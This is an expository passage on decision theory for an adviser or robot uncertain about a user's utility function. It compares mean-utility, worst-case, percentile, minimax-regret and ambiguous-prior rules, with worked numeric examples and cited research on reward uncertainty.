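Planning for the worst case also depends on where each utility function has its zero. In the opening example, adding 0.8 to both options' utilities under the second function raises A's lowest value to 0.8, while B's remains 0.75. The worst-case rule then selects A instead of B, although the user's preferences haven't changed. The mean and the regrets still give the same choices. Shared anchors fix the zero point for an adviser, but a robot's rewards often have no anchors. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore measured rewards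 relative to a reference point, and got the best results when that point was the average features from the training environment.

They also had to choose whether to find the worst reward function for a whole path or for each step separately. The step-by-step method can guard against a combination of preferences that no one could have. Suppose a path has one step on sand and one on mud, and the person values one terrain at 1 and the other at −1, but the planner doesn't know which. The path is worth 0 either way, but the step-by-step method scores it −2 because it assumes the worst about each terrain. This method still worked better in the tests. The researchers suspect this was because their samples rarely included a single reward function that was bad for every dangerous terrain at once.

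### Counting risk twice

The main argument for maximizing the mean is that utilities already include the user's attitude to risk. In a standard gamble, a user who dislikes risk gives higher utilities to safe, middling outcomes, which raises B's score. Averaged over the two utility functions, with shared anchors, A is equivalent to an 81 percent chance of the best outcome and B to a 75 percent chance. An adviser who selects B because A is risky counts the user's dislike of risk twice and gives up six percentage points of that chance. This comparison assumes, as before, that the gap between the anchors matters equally under both functions.

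Extra caution can also violate the axioms of expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists *independence* as one of these axioms. It requires that a preference between two options stay the same when each is mixed with the same third option in the same proportions.

Suppose the user gets option C if a fair coin lands on heads, and A or B if it lands on tails. The adviser must choose between A and B before the toss. C has utility 0 under the first utility function and 0.9 under the second. Choosing A gives an expected utility of 0.45 under both functions, while choosing B gives 0.375 under the first and 0.825 under the second. The fifth percentile is therefore 0.45 for A and 0.375 for B, so an adviser who maximizes the fifth percentile chooses A. If the coin lands on tails and the adviser can reconsider, the fifth percentile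 is 0 for A and 0.75 for B, so the adviser switches to B.

Expectimax no longer finds the best strategy when such reversals occur, because the right choice at one node can depend on branches the user never reaches. The adviser has to compare whole strategies and then stick to the chosen one even when another looks better. Minimax regret avoids the reversal in this example, since C adds the same amount to both options, but it has other problems, as the example with Z shows.

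Defenders of caution can reply that the axioms apply to one person's preferences, and that the user has not chosen to take this gamble. A user with the second utility function knows that A is worthless to them. The risk exists only because the adviser does not know which utility function the user has. Boutilier and colleagues write that a recommendation with nearly the best expected utility is "cold comfort" to someone for whom it turns out badly.

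This reply is strongest when the adviser serves many people. Among 1,000 users, giving everyone A instead of B raises utility by 0.15 each for 900 people and lowers it by 0.75 each for the other 100. The total gain is 135 and the total loss is 75. An adviser might still reject A on the grounds that large losses to a few people matter more than small gains to many. That is a view about fairness between users, and the adviser should defend it as such, not as a correction to any single user's attitude to risk.

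Asking the user may avoid the dispute. If the user accurately identified their utility function, the mean would rise from 0.81 to 0.885, and nobody would receive the wrong option. Recommending B without asking lowers the mean by 0.06.

### Doubt about the prior

A better reason for choosing B is that the probability of 0.9 may be wrong. A is better on average only if the probability of the first utility function is above 5/6. Suppose the adviser got the figure from ten earlier users, nine of whom had the first function. If every possible share of users with that function was equally likely beforehand, Bayes' theorem gives a probability of 10/12, or 5/6, that the next user has it, so A and B are equally good. With 90 out of 100 earlier users, the probability is 91/102, and A is worth 0.80. The mean-utility rule therefore already allows for a small sample, provided that the adviser calculates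 the probability correctly instead of using the proportion in the data.

An adviser who cannot settle on one prior can use a range. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a rule that selects the option whose lowest expected utility across the range is highest. If the probability of the first function could be anywhere from 0.85 to 0.95, A's lowest expected utility is 0.765, so A is still better. If it could be anywhere from 0.7 to 1, A's lowest is 0.63, and B is better. A less pessimistic rule averages an option's expected utility under the best-estimate prior with its lowest expected utility, weighting the first by the adviser's confidence *c* in that estimate. With the wider range, A scores 0.81*c* + 0.63(1 − *c*), which exceeds B's 0.75 when *c* is above two thirds.

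Evidence about the population can reduce caution that comes from doubting the prior. If a survey of a million similar people found that 90 percent had the first utility function, an adviser who had only doubted the prior would recommend A. An adviser who maximized the fifth percentile would still recommend B, because that rule penalizes the spread of utilities even when the adviser knows the distribution exactly.

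*Risk-Averse MDPs under Reward Ambiguity* (Ruan, Chen and Ho, 2023) includes both kinds of caution in one model. The true distribution of rewards can be anywhere within a distance θ of an estimate. The paper proves that a policy's mean under the worst such distribution is its estimated mean minus a penalty. The penalty is θ times a measure of the policy's expected discounted visits to each state and action, and does not depend on how spread out the estimated rewards are. In one common version, the penalty is larger for a policy that concentrates its visits on a few states and actions, because an error about those rewards would affect it more.

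For percentiles, they prove that if the estimated distribution has a bell-like shape, doubt about it has the same effect as using a stricter percentile. Something similar happens in the opening example, where A is better at the fifteenth percentile. If the second utility function's probability could be 0.16 instead of 0.10, A's fifteenth percentile could be 0, so the adviser switches to B. The adviser would also choose B by using the ninth percentile with the original probabilities. An adviser should therefore explain whether a strict percentile reflects doubt about the distribution or a wish to avoid bad outcomes, since better data can remove only the doubt.

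Ruan and colleagues also found that percentiles can be easier to estimate than tail averages. With 1,000 samples from distributions with frequent extreme values, a planner using percentiles identified the better of two actions more often than one using tail averages. In further tests, their combination of mean and percentile did better than the method of Brown and colleagues on both measures. The comparison covered five cautious methods, so it does not show an advantage over planning on a well-estimated mean.

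### Mistakes that cannot be undone

Planning on updated means already favors options that the user can reverse. Suppose that A is permanent, but a user who starts with B will learn which utility function is theirs and can then switch. If starting with B lowers every later utility by 0.02, its expected utility is 0.9 × 0.88 + 0.1 × 0.73 = 0.865, compared with 0.81 for choosing A immediately. The adviser should therefore start with B, even without any extra aversion to risk.

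Neither maximizing mean utility nor following the cautious rules protects a user whose utility function the adviser has left out. Minimax regret covers only the functions still in the set, and percentiles cover only those in the distribution. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot work well unless the prior gives some weight to a reasonable approximation of the true rewards. For permanent decisions, an adviser can add a safeguard that does not depend on which utility functions it has included, such as requiring the user's explicit consent.
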